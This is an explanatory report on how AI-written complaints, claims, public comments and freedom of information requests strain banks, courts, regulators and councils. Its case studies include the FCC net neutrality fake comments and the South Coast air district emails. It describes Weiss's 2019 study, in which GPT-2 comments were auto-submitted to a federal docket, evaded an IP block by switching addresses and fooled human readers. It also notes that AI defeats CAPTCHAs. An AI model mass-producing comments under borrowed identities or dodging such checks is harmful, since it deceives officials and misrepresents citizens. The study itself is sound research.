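# AI-written complaints, petitions and claims, and the institutions that must answer them

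## Why institutions relied on filing being hard work

People use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write complaints, petitions and claims to companies, public authorities and courts. These submissions range from a letter about a bank charge to a full lawsuit. The practice spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and officials and judges in several countries have since reported receiving more submissions, longer ones, or both. Staff still read and decide most of them themselves.

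### What the recipient owes

A company's complaint desk must give the customer an answer. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms. Its *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* require a bank or insurer to investigate each complaint "competently, diligently and impartially", decide whether to uphold it, explain the decision and offer redress where appropriate. The FCA expects firms to deal with almost all complaints within eight weeks. A customer who dislikes the answer can go to an ombudsman, a body that settles complaints against firms or public authorities, usually free of charge and less formally than a court. The ombudsman must decide the individual dispute, and firms must comply promptly with any award from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service.

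A regulator oversees a whole field, so a complaint is partly a tip about where to look, and the regulator's duties to the complainant vary by statute. European data protection authorities must handle complaints free of charge, investigate them "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant the outcome. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a man who had sent the Austrian authority 77 complaints against different organisations in about 20 months. The authority had refused to act on a further complaint in the series because it found his use of the procedure excessive. The court held that an authority can charge a fee or refuse a complaint on this ground only if it shows an abusive intention, such as a wish to paralyse its work, and that a large number of complaints is not enough. It added that governments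 must give authorities the means to process all the complaints they receive, and must increase those means if complaints increase.

Courts have the greatest obligations to the people who file. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing "within a reasonable time" before an independent tribunal. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, quoted that passage in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*. He put the number of disputes in England and Wales at some 15 million a year.

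These institutions are not funded to hear everyone who has a case. Governments plan services around an expected level of use, as the Dutch research organisation TNO observed in *When AI floods government services* (2026), and many people who could claim never do. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, cites one estimate that 120 million legal problems go unresolved in the United States every year and another that state courts handle 100 million cases. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, argues in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that many public services stay viable only because slow and confusing procedures wear eligible people down. The usual word for such obstacles is friction, which covers anything that makes filing harder, intended or not.

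### Three kinds of burden

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014), a study of American social programmes, gives the standard account of the demands that dealing with the state places on a person. It divides them into three parts.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Surveys of people eligible for a large US tax credit for low earners found that 43% had never heard of it and 33% wrongly thought they did not qualify. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, supplying documents and answering officials' further demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's affairs. In a survey of Americans who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27% said they would not apply.

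Moynihan and colleagues accept that many administrative burdens serve a legitimate purpose, such as telling eligible applicants from ineligible ones. But they argue that politicians often choose the level of burden deliberately, because a longer form attracts less notice than a cut in benefits.

Legal disputes have an even earlier hurdle. Arbel borrows the sequence "naming, blaming, claiming" from legal sociology, in which a person has to notice an injury, hold somebody responsible for it and then recast it as a breach of a right. One of Arbel's examples is a housekeeper in Queens whose employers promised $600 a week and paid $300. The press account used the word "stiffing", which expresses a grievance but not yet a claim for breach of contract. Sociologists believe most potential disputes end at these early stages, although the data are limited.

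AI reduces all of these burdens, to different degrees. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, match each burden to the abilities that reduce it. A model can reduce learning costs by putting regulations into plain language and checking a person's circumstances against the eligibility rules. It can reduce compliance costs by writing in the expected legal register and, if it has access to files and a web browser, by collecting documents, working through an official website and tracking deadlines. Software can reduce the psychological burden by remembering the history of a case, so that the claimant need not explain it again to each new official, and by chasing progress or dealing with a rejection letter unprompted. Any free chatbot can explain and write, but much of the rest requires software that can act outside the chat window.

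### Drafting and filing

A chatbot that drafts a complaint turns a person's account into a document, though people often call this "filing". In Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes*, Vos describes how AI can turn a tenant's "lengthy ramblings" about a landlord into an orderly legal claim in a few minutes. The tenant must still find the right form, paste in the text, attach the tenancy agreement, pay any fee and submit the claim. Drafting therefore removes the work that used to need a lawyer or a confident writer, but leaves the clerical work to the tenant.

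A service that files for a fee takes over the clerical part too, leaving the customer with little to do beyond signing up. Since before chatbots existed, claims management companies have used templates to file flight-delay and injury claims in bulk, in exchange for a share of the winnings. AI makes each extra claim cheaper for them to prepare. Unlike a person with a single grievance, these firms also have a reason to look for more people with claims.

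An AI agent can prepare and submit a filing by itself. Loosemore asked one, called OpenClaw, whether the council tax band on his house was fair. It replied that the band was higher than his neighbours' and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but estimated in Computer Weekly that, with one click and at a cost of about 12p, it would have gathered floor areas and past sale prices from public databases, written the appeal and submitted it. TNO describes other uses that existing technology allows, such as agents that phone an office with a synthetic voice, or that search for benefits a person could claim and apply for them.

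So far, officials have mainly noticed AI being used for drafting. In nearly all of the 84 suspected surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people used AI to produce text and handled the other steps themselves. This finding may understate how much AI already does beyond drafting, because a caseworker can often recognise a chatbot's prose in a free-text letter, while a form with short fields looks the same whether a person or AI completed it. Schmitz and colleagues also define "AI agent" broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search, so "agentic flooding", explained below, does not necessarily mean that software submitted the filings.

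### The filing rule

Economists of law reduce the decision to file to a comparison. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, states it for lawsuits: a plaintiff sues when the cost of suing is less than the expected benefit. If *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of winning and *c* the cost of filing, a person files when

*p* × *V* > *c*

The cost here includes time and worry as well as money. The rule assumes indifference to risk, so a person who fears losing will need better odds before filing.

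Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people each have a £200 claim and a 40% chance of winning. The expected value of each claim is 0.4 × £200 = £80, so people file if doing so costs them less than £80, counting their time and effort in money. That cost varies from person to person. A retired solicitor may need half an hour, while someone who dreads official letters may put it off for months. If the costs are spread evenly from £0 to £400, one person in five falls below £80, and 20,000 file. If AI narrows the range to between £0 and £100, four in five fall below £80, and 80,000 file, even though nobody has suffered a new wrong and no rule has changed.

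In this example, halving the highest cost doubles the number of claims, until that cost reaches £80 and all 100,000 people file. Better drafting can also increase the value of a claim. If a more persuasive letter raised the chance of success to 50%, the claim would be worth £100, and almost everyone would file at the new, lower costs.

Real people behave less predictably than those in the example. Moynihan and colleagues stress that a burden that looks trivial to the administrator who designed it can put a claimant off altogether. The example also uses the same odds for everybody, which leaves out the theory that obstacles select the more deserving claimants. Schmitz and colleagues think the rule still describes crowds reasonably well. They point out that, before chatbots, reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services.

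A backlog builds when an institution receives more claims than it can decide. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the body receiving these claims can decide 25,000 a year. It can easily handle 20,000, but if 80,000 arrive each year, the backlog grows by 55,000 a year and after the first year amounts to more than two years' work. If each case also takes 50% longer to read and decide, the same staff can decide only 25,000 ÷ 1.5, or about 16,700, and the backlog grows by some 63,300 a year. At that pace, the body would fall behind even with the original 20,000 claims.

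The example assumes more spare capacity than many public services have. They run close to their limit because budgets are tight, procedures are inefficient or the law requires them to keep overheads down. Courts are also limited by the wish to have human beings decide cases, which the newsletter AI as Normal Technology treats as the final bottleneck in legal work.

The filing rule gives claimants no reason to hold back for the sake of others in the queue. Shavell notes that plaintiffs consider their own costs but not those of the defendant and the state, and so may overlook around half of a lawsuit's total cost. This can lead to too many suits. There can also be too few, because plaintiffs ignore the benefit of making others more careful. In one of Shavell's examples, a $10 precaution would cut the risk of a $1,000 accident from 10% to 1%, but suing would cost the victim $3,000, so no victim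 sues and nobody takes the precaution. If victims did sue, the expected total cost to society, including legal costs, would fall from $100 to $70. Cheaper filing might lead victims to bring such claims.

### When a rise becomes a flood

Schmitz and colleagues call a surge "agentic flooding" when AI agents cause it and it substantially strains the service. Quantitative flooding means more requests, as when the 20,000 claims become 80,000. Qualitative flooding means longer or more complex requests, as when each claim takes 50% longer to handle. A surge can be both, but a remedy for the first may do nothing for the second. For example, a limit of one complaint per person does not make each complaint shorter. Their definition covers government services, but the same arithmetic applies to a bank's complaint desk.

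A surge in filings can include many valid claims. In the invented example, 40,000 of the 100,000 people would win if they filed, but only 8,000 of them won when filing was hard. The larger caseload includes the other 32,000, though they must wait for the institution to reach their claims. Outside the example, the proportion of valid claims could rise or fall, because the difficulty of filing keeps out both valid and abusive claims. Arbel doubts that anyone can confidently predict the net effect.

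The timing of a rise in cases does not show whether AI caused it. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received around 40,000 in 2023–24 and about 44,000 in 2024–25, and its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, projected 50,000 to 55,000 for 2025–26. Hatcher said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the principal cause. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), who report the speech in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, think it unclear whether, where or how far AI is responsible for rising caseloads, and note that new legislation on rights or procedures can also increase them. The commission's figures leave room for doubt too, because the steepest rise, of roughly a third, came in 2023–24, whereas Hatcher dates the clear disruption to 2025.

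Similar doubts apply to other series. Some of those that Schmitz and colleagues plot began rising before ChatGPT existed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises research on American lawsuits for neglecting the economy, which has long influenced how many people sue without a lawyer. Even Vos, who expects AI to bring many more claims, said only that it "may be" behind the recent increase in the county court.

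Tomlinson and Meers also ask how AI would increase caseloads. A chatbot might tell people that they have a claim, in which case a tribunal would expect to hear from people who had never thought of their problem as a legal matter. Or it might only do the writing for people who had known for some time that they had a claim but had never got round to filling in the form.

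## Public comments on proposed rules, from the FCC in 2017 to a California air regulator in 2025

Public comments concern a proposed rule that will apply to everybody, not one person's case, and the government body that receives them does not have to send each writer a decision. Comments therefore take less work to handle than complaints or lawsuits. They are also easier to fake, because the writer does not have to show a loss, and a company or campaign with a stake in the rule can gain from thousands of comments in other people's names. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, supporters of both sides in the FCC's net neutrality dispute submitted millions of fake comments.

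### Notice and comment

US federal agencies write many of the detailed rules that put statutes into effect. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites "written data, views, or arguments" from interested people before it adopts a final one. Lawyers call this procedure "notice and comment" and the public file of the proposal and responses a "docket". According to Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, the courts expect the agency to read and consider any comment that could be relevant to its decision, respond to the significant ones and justify the final rule in light of them. The agency may set aside comments that are plainly irrelevant, nonsensical or repetitive, and those under an obviously false name, such as the ten submitted as "Elvis Presley" in 2017.

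Agencies are meant to consider the information in comments, not count them as votes. According to a 1941 official report that laid the groundwork for the Act, an agency's knowledge "is rarely complete" and it has to learn the views of the people its rules affect. On that reasoning, ten thousand copies of a letter give an agency no more information than one copy, but a single letter with a new fact may oblige it to reconsider. Weiss gives an example from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which has its own comment procedure for states that want to depart from federal rules. Courts blocked such departures in three states because officials had not considered comments showing that the changes would defeat the programme's purpose.

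Campaigns still pay for large numbers of comments, presumably because they expect officials, or the politicians and reporters who watch those officials, to notice the volume. The web makes it easy to submit comments in bulk. Federal law has required agencies to accept comments online since 2002, and a typical form has only a text box, an option to attach a file and a submit button.

### The net neutrality docket

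In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, proposed to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all websites alike. It received more than 22 million comments and voted 3–2 for repeal that December.

In May 2021, Letitia James, the Attorney General of New York, published an investigation which concluded that about 18 million of those comments were fake. The investigators traced 8.5 million to Broadband for America, an industry group that wanted the repeal, according to *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021), a summary by New York's society of accountants (NYSSCPA). The group spent $4.2 million to create an appearance of popular support, or about 49 cents a comment.

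Most of that money went to buying names. The group's contractors hired lead generators, which collect people's details online and sell them to advertisers. These firms offered gift cards and sweepstakes entries to people who filled in a form, and were supposed to use the same form to recruit them for the campaign, a method called co-registration. In a statement carried by WBFO (2021), James accused marketing companies of "co-opting their identities and fabricating responses". Someone who signed up for a gift card could therefore appear on a federal docket, under their real name and address, as an opponent of net neutrality without ever having expressed that opinion.

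The same investigation also found fake comments in favour of keeping the rules. A 19-year-old college student sent 7.7 million and an unknown source sent another 1.6 million, HuffPost reported. Software generated the fake names and addresses on these comments. Together they total 9.3 million, slightly more than the industry's total. This corrects Weiss's 2019 account, which relied on the analyses then available and described the fakes as overwhelmingly a campaign for repeal.

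Invented names call for different defences from real names used by someone else. If the FCC had looked up each commenter in an address database, it could have rejected most of the student's comments, but the industry's would have passed because the people named in them existed.

Three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. That was slightly more than the industry had spent on the whole campaign. The broadband companies, which had hired contractors and asked few questions, paid no penalty because investigators found no evidence that they knew about the fraud. James's office did not find that they had broken New York law, but it wrote that their conduct "raises serious concerns", as quoted by Law&Crime.

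Much of the text came from templates, in which a program fills each slot in a sentence with a phrase from a short list, and no language model was involved. Weiss reproduces a sentence from one campaign of 1.3 million comments and divides it into eight slots with three options each. That gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions of the sentence, and a comment made of several such sentences has far more. But every version has the same structure, which the analyst Jeff Kao later used to identify the whole campaign.

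### Weiss's experiment of 2019

Weiss tested whether a language model could write comments without a template and whether a federal website would accept them. The comments addressed Idaho's proposal to add work requirements to Medicaid. Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments that people had sent about similar proposals in 17 other states, replaced the place names with Idaho ones, and used the edited comments to train the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released that year. The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them and kept the 1,001 that made the most sense.

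A short program then opened the comment page, pasted in a text, submitted it, waited a random interval and started again. It ran for four days in October 2019. After it sent 897 comments from one internet address in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the site refused further connections from that address, so the program switched to addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and sent the rest without trouble. The docket closed with 1,810 comments, 55.3% of them from the program. Weiss told the agency at once and withdrew all the program's comments.

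For the second half of the study, Weiss recruited readers through an online marketplace for paid tasks. The 108 who passed a screening test each classified 20 comments, drawn from an equal mix of machine and human ones. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They recognised 67% of the human comments but only 31% of the machine's. An official who sorted that docket by eye with the same accuracy would have accepted more than two-thirds of the machine's comments and rejected a third of the genuine ones. One human comment that readers often mistook for a machine's began "[Insert Comment Here]", apparently because somebody had forgotten to delete the instructions on a campaign's form.

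These readers were not officials, and they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. Weiss had also removed the model's nonsense by hand, but that editing is no longer needed because today's chatbots write fluent comments on any proposal without special training. Even in 2019, Weiss put the cost at under $100, or less than ten cents a comment, compared with the industry's 49 cents. The comparison favors the program, however, because it only had to fill in a comment box and Weiss did not have to buy any identities.

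### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric models. The rules set sales targets for heat pumps, rising to 90% of heater sales by 2036, and put a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected them by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

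The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before the vote, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation from February 2026, traces the emails to CiviClick through public records. CiviClick, a Washington company, sells software for organising letters to officials and advertises itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He has not disclosed who paid for the campaign.

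The district's staff became suspicious because several messages under different people's names had come from a single CiviClick address, and one message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had drafted. Neither proves forgery, since an advocacy platform may send mail for people who agreed to it, and a real person can write a muddled email. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the staff therefore contacted 172 of the named senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they had no knowledge of one.

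Three denials establish that the campaign put some people's names to emails they did not recognise, but show very little about how many. If the five people who answered had been a random sample of all the senders, the true share of unrecognised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% by the usual statistical standard, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000. But they were not a random sample, because 167 others did not answer. People who discover a letter they never wrote have a strong reason to reply, which would inflate the share of denials, but people who have never heard of the matter may take the district's enquiry for spam and delete it. Some people may also have clicked on an advertisement months earlier and forgotten. The district declined to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

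The company and the consultant describe the campaign as large but ordinary. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, told the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that the company had approached more than half a million people in the region from its own database. By those figures, about one email arrived for every 25 people approached, which is not an absurd rate for a subject that affects household bills. Klink told the *Los Angeles Times* that the district had failed to inform residents about the cost of the rules and that CiviClick had made it "easy for them to voice their concerns directly to board members". Neither account explains why the three people knew nothing of the letters sent in their names.

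### Borrowed names or generated text

The *Los Angeles Times* headline, as reprinted, called the emails "AI-generated", but the article said that nobody outside CiviClick knew how the company had used AI in the campaign. CiviClick's website offered AI help with writing individual letters, which look more spontaneous than form letters. Clevinger later confirmed that the company sells such tools but denied to both the newspaper and Takemura that it had used them in this case. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, called the denial hard to believe and asked for a formal investigation. *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, in *Planning Magazine*, said only that an AI platform "may have helped" to generate the emails.

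Public evidence shows that emails surged in 2025 and that at least a few names were probably used without consent, but it does not prove that AI was involved. The case would count as agentic flooding only if AI tools had caused the surge. Whether they did would matter little to the people whose names appeared. In the 2017 net neutrality docket, a template and a list of addresses were enough to misrepresent millions of Americans, and the same method would have been enough for 20,000 emails in 2025. A board member who receives the same letter 500 times soon recognises a campaign, but AI could vary the wording so that the letters seem to come from 500 people writing independently.

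The effect on the vote is just as hard to isolate. District insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant with a commercial interest in saying so, claimed in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But the board also faced other opposition to the rules. By Klink's own count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed them. The Trump administration's chief federal prosecutor in the region had threatened to sue if the board adopted a ban or penalties on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails or any of these other pressures may well have mattered.

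Similar complaints have come from two other places. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders told them they had sent nothing. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a group organised by the Bay Area Council, a business association, used another platform, Speak4, to email the regional air board about the board's rules on gas appliances. The *San Francisco Chronicle* found that at least 10 of these emails had been sent without the named person's consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis, told the paper, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter" (reprinted in CleanTechnica, 2026). *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the campaign sent at least 85 emails. If there were 85, at least one in nine was unauthorised, which is a firmer estimate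 than any from the South Coast, though from a much smaller campaign.

Staff at the Bay Area air district recommended in spring 2026 that the board delay its water heater rule by a year. Green also reports that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the council was campaigning on the rules. Neither Chevron nor the council has explained what the money was for. The *Chronicle* exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began, so the payment does not show that Chevron financed them.

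Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign, and state lawmakers joined the request to the attorney general. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura's article appeared in March 2026.

### Whether fake comments are a crisis

Scholars examined mass campaigns, comments under false names and software-generated comments in a 2021 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They advised agencies to take some simple and some technical precautions, but judged that such comments were not a crisis and did not generally undermine notice and comment.

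The case for that view rests on the law, which requires an agency to answer arguments and gives it no use for a tally. A fake comment therefore does harm only if the agency believes a false fact in it, or if the volume of fakes buries useful comments. Even the net neutrality docket fits this view, because the fakes were split almost equally between the two sides and the FCC had to defend the repeal with reasons, whatever the count.

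By contrast, the South Coast board's members, some elected and others appointed, vote on the staff's proposals, and Klink's campaign wrote to them directly. An elected official has good reason to want to know how many constituents object, so 20,000 emails matter more than one. The number was even more striking because the board usually receives few comments. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon described an even more vulnerable body, a city of fewer than 10,000 people that receives 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting and must act that week.

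The ACUS study concerned federal agencies, so a vote by a regional board does not refute it. The vote does suggest that the study's reassurance is more reliable where professional staff decide on the strength of written reasons than where politicians decide and treat the number of messages they receive as a measure of public opinion. Better text generators also weaken that reassurance for federal agencies in one respect. Staff could handle the template comments of 2017 in bulk, using software that groups similar comments. If a million comments each made the argument differently, staff would have to read them all properly or find a lawful reason not to.

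### H.R. 9643

U.S. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana has proposed a remedy for federal dockets, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), H.R. 9643. The bill revives one from the previous Congress and was before the House Oversight Committee on 22 July 2026.

The bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible", at the moment of submission, that a human being is sending the comment. Agencies would also have to identify and label mass comments, which the bill defines as large organised batches of identical or "substantively identical" comments from different signatories. An agency could post one sample and the number received instead of publishing every copy. The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments. Congress's auditors would report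 within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how to recognise them. The bill describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process" and would not change agencies' duty to consider them.

A check for a human sender would have stopped or at least slowed Weiss's program, but it would not stop a person from pasting in a chatbot's text or signing a neighbour's name. The labelling rule should work well on form letters. It is harder to apply when every letter has its own wording and anecdote, because officials must then decide how similar two comments must be to count as "substantively identical". The bill covers only federal rulemaking, so it would not have applied to the South Coast emails.

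### California's SB 1159

California went further with SB 1159, which Cabaldon wrote. The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and under the state's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor's official announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes it as requiring comments at local government meetings to come from real people.

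SB 1159 (text reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026) amends seven laws on public records, open meetings, state rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning so that "person", "member of the public" and similar terms exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots. People may still use AI for their own dealings with government if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", but the text sets no numerical limit. A separate section forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to give the false impression that a real person contacted a public agency.

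The South Coast affair was the main argument for the bill, and accounts of it had become exaggerated. Cabaldon told an Assembly committee that at least 20,000 comments had been "generated by AI". A coalition of cities and counties wrote that "many" of the people the district contacted had been unaware of the messages, but only three had told the district this.

The Act probably would not have prevented the campaign that inspired it. If the 20,000 residents agreed to send one email each, the Act allows that as participation at an ordinary volume, even if a chatbot wrote every word. If they did not agree, the ban on false impressions applies only to someone who knowingly used AI, and Clevinger denies doing so. Someone who forged the emails from a template, without AI, would be liable only under other laws, such as those on identity theft.

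Another gap in enforcement involves certain official "disclosure verification" tools that the Act lets agencies use to look for AI. An earlier state law requires AI developers to provide these tools, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1159* (2026), describes as detecting AI in sound, images and video. They might expose a synthetic speaker at an online hearing, but not an AI-written email, which contains only text. The committee also pointed out that no agency had been treating AI systems as people, and said it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

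Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, fearing that it would go too far. Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias or without giving a name or address, so an official checking whether a commenter is human may have to ask for information that the law lets people withhold. The First Amendment Coalition worried that an agency could avoid answering a request by declaring an awkward correspondent to be an AI. It was also concerned for reporters and researchers who use AI to send the same records request to agencies across the state. The committee responded by adding the exception for a person's own use of AI, but a reporter who writes to several hundred agencies in one afternoon may struggle to show that this is "ordinary participation".

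## Freedom of information requests and letters to councils, in Australia and Britain

An agency must reply separately to everyone who sends a freedom of information (FOI) request, whereas it can respond to thousands of public comments with one explanation of its final rule. Australia's federal FOI Act dates from 1982 and the United Kingdom's from 2000, and Scotland has its own. Under all three, people can ask a public authority for information it holds without giving a reason, and the authority must release it or say which exemption allows a refusal. Australian agencies have 30 days to decide, and British authorities have 20 working days. Applying is free, and a request can be a single sentence in an email.

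Answering a request takes far longer than writing one. Australian public servants spent more than a million hours on requests in 2023–24, according to evidence in *Chapter 2* of an Australian Senate committee's report on a bill to change the Freedom of Information Act. That is nearly 30 hours for each request received. For a typical request for personal information, an official at the Department of Home Affairs has to check about 175 pages by hand before release.

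### When an authority can refuse

British authorities have two main grounds for refusing a request because of the work or trouble it causes. The first, section 12 of the UK Act, covers requests that would cost too much to answer. Regulations made in 2004 set the limit at £600 for central government and £450 for most other bodies. Staff time is counted at £25 an hour, so the limits allow 24 and 18 hours of work respectively. Only time spent finding and extracting the information counts, so authorities cannot include the time staff spend working out what a long request means.

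Section 14 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act covers vexatious and repeated requests. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, tells authorities to consider the burden, motive and value of a request. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that the test does not depend on how the requester produced it.

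An Australian agency can refuse a request that would "substantially and unreasonably divert" its resources, or one that does not identify the documents wanted. It cannot reject a single request as vexatious. Instead, it must persuade the Australian Information Commissioner to declare the person vexatious, which is difficult when the law lets people apply anonymously and the agency cannot prove that several abusive requests came from one sender.

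### Australia's proposed fees

In September 2025 Australia's Labor government introduced a bill that would have banned anonymous requests, allowed application fees, and let agencies reject individual requests as vexatious or frivolous. Agencies could have refused any request likely to take more than 40 hours. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Strengthening the Freedom of Information Framework*, said the changes would save money on "frivolous and automated requests". Mark Butler, the health minister, told reporters, "Many of them we're sure are AI-bot generated requests," and added that foreign powers or criminal gangs might be involved.

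Officials could not back this up when the Senate committee questioned them that October. Rintoul reported in *Labor's blame of 'AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs' for FOI attack* that Brooke Hartigan of Home Affairs said "we don't have any numbers of our system being approached by bots". A witness from Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, knew of no attempt by hostile foreign groups or criminals to use the Act.

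Celeste Moran, a senior official in the Attorney-General's Department, made a more modest claim. She told the committee that some agencies had received requests written with the help of AI. These were often voluminous and hard to understand, and staff sometimes had to go back to the applicant several times to find out what they wanted. Her evidence concerns how hard it is to handle requests from people using chatbots, not how many there are, and it rests on the impressions of agencies that keep no count. Moran also cited American election offices that received masses of automated requests around the 2020 presidential election, two years before ChatGPT was released.

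Australian government agencies and ministers received 43,456 freedom of information requests in 2024–25, 25% more than the year before. Nobody recorded how many were written with a chatbot's help.

Freedom of information (FOI) requests to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's regulator of online harm, rose by 2,288% in 2023–24. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited the rise in parliament while warning that AI could let one person disrupt an entire agency. But Startup Daily's *Why Albanese government claims that AI is behind a surge in FOI* (2025) traced the requests to a web form set up by the Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group in dispute with the regulator. People entered their details and the form sent a request for any documents eSafety held about them. Reuben Kirkham, the group's co-founder, called it "more or less 1990s technology" and said it used no AI. Kirkham has an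 interest in saying so, but eSafety also attributes the applications to many real people in its own disclosure log.

The requests still put a heavy load on the regulator. eSafety said that many were part of an "end eSafety" campaign meant to divert its resources, and that supporters had admitted this on social media. The episode shows that people using a simple form can overwhelm an agency, which is a reason to reform the Act whether or not AI is involved. But it is a poor argument for the fee, because the bill exempted people requesting their own personal information, as these applicants were.

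The fee would have raised little money. Witnesses expected it to be around $50, in line with the $30 to $57.65 that most Australian states and territories charge. In 2024–25, 74% of requests were for personal information, which leaves about 11,300 that might have incurred a fee. If all those applicants had paid, the government would have collected about $565,000. Rowland said the system cost $86.2 million in 2023–24, so any real saving had to come from people deciding not to apply.

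Critics argued that a $50 fee would deter the wrong people. The Australian Lawyers Alliance told the committee that a hostile foreign government would willingly pay it, while a small news outlet that sends tens or hundreds of requests a year might not be able to afford it. Supporters of a nominal fee replied that even a small sum would stop automated requests. That is plausible for bulk requests, since 600 would cost $30,000, but the fee would do nothing about a single request that a chatbot has made six pages long.

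The 40-hour limit would have applied to those longer requests. The department said some had taken more than 200 hours, and stressed that agencies could choose to go over the limit. Investigative researchers replied that a single inquiry into a subject such as immigration detention could easily exceed it. The Law Council of Australia also objected that an agency with badly organised records would reach 40 hours sooner and so could refuse more requests.

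Greens senator David Shoebridge asked why departments did not put a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, on their online forms. Officials replied that requests also arrive by email and post. The Information Commissioner's guidelines suggest such a check but also tell agencies to accept requests sent in other ways, so a program could avoid the puzzle by sending an email. Schmitz and colleagues think AI has already made CAPTCHAs ineffective.

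The House of Representatives passed the bill in November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026, so the fees never took effect. The Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) now lists it as "Not Proceeding". Finance Minister Katy Gallagher conceded that the government lacked the votes and promised to bring reforms back, according to SBS's *Government's controversial freedom of information reforms dropped after broad opposition*. In October 2026, The Point's *'Financial coercion'* reported that independent and minor-party politicians wanted to stop the government using legal costs to discourage requests.

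### Record numbers in Britain

Monitored British central government departments and agencies received 94,526 requests in 2025, almost 14% more than in 2024 and the most since monitoring began in 2005, according to Civil Service World's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*. Scottish public bodies received 111,241 in 2025–26, up 13%. Both figures count all requests, whether or not people used AI to write them.

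The evidence that AI is behind part of the increase comes from FOI officers, who said they were seeing more AI-generated requests and more complex ones, some of which misquoted the law. The ICO responded with *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (May 2026). The guidance describes requests that are "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*. The ICO's announcement gave no figures for any of this.

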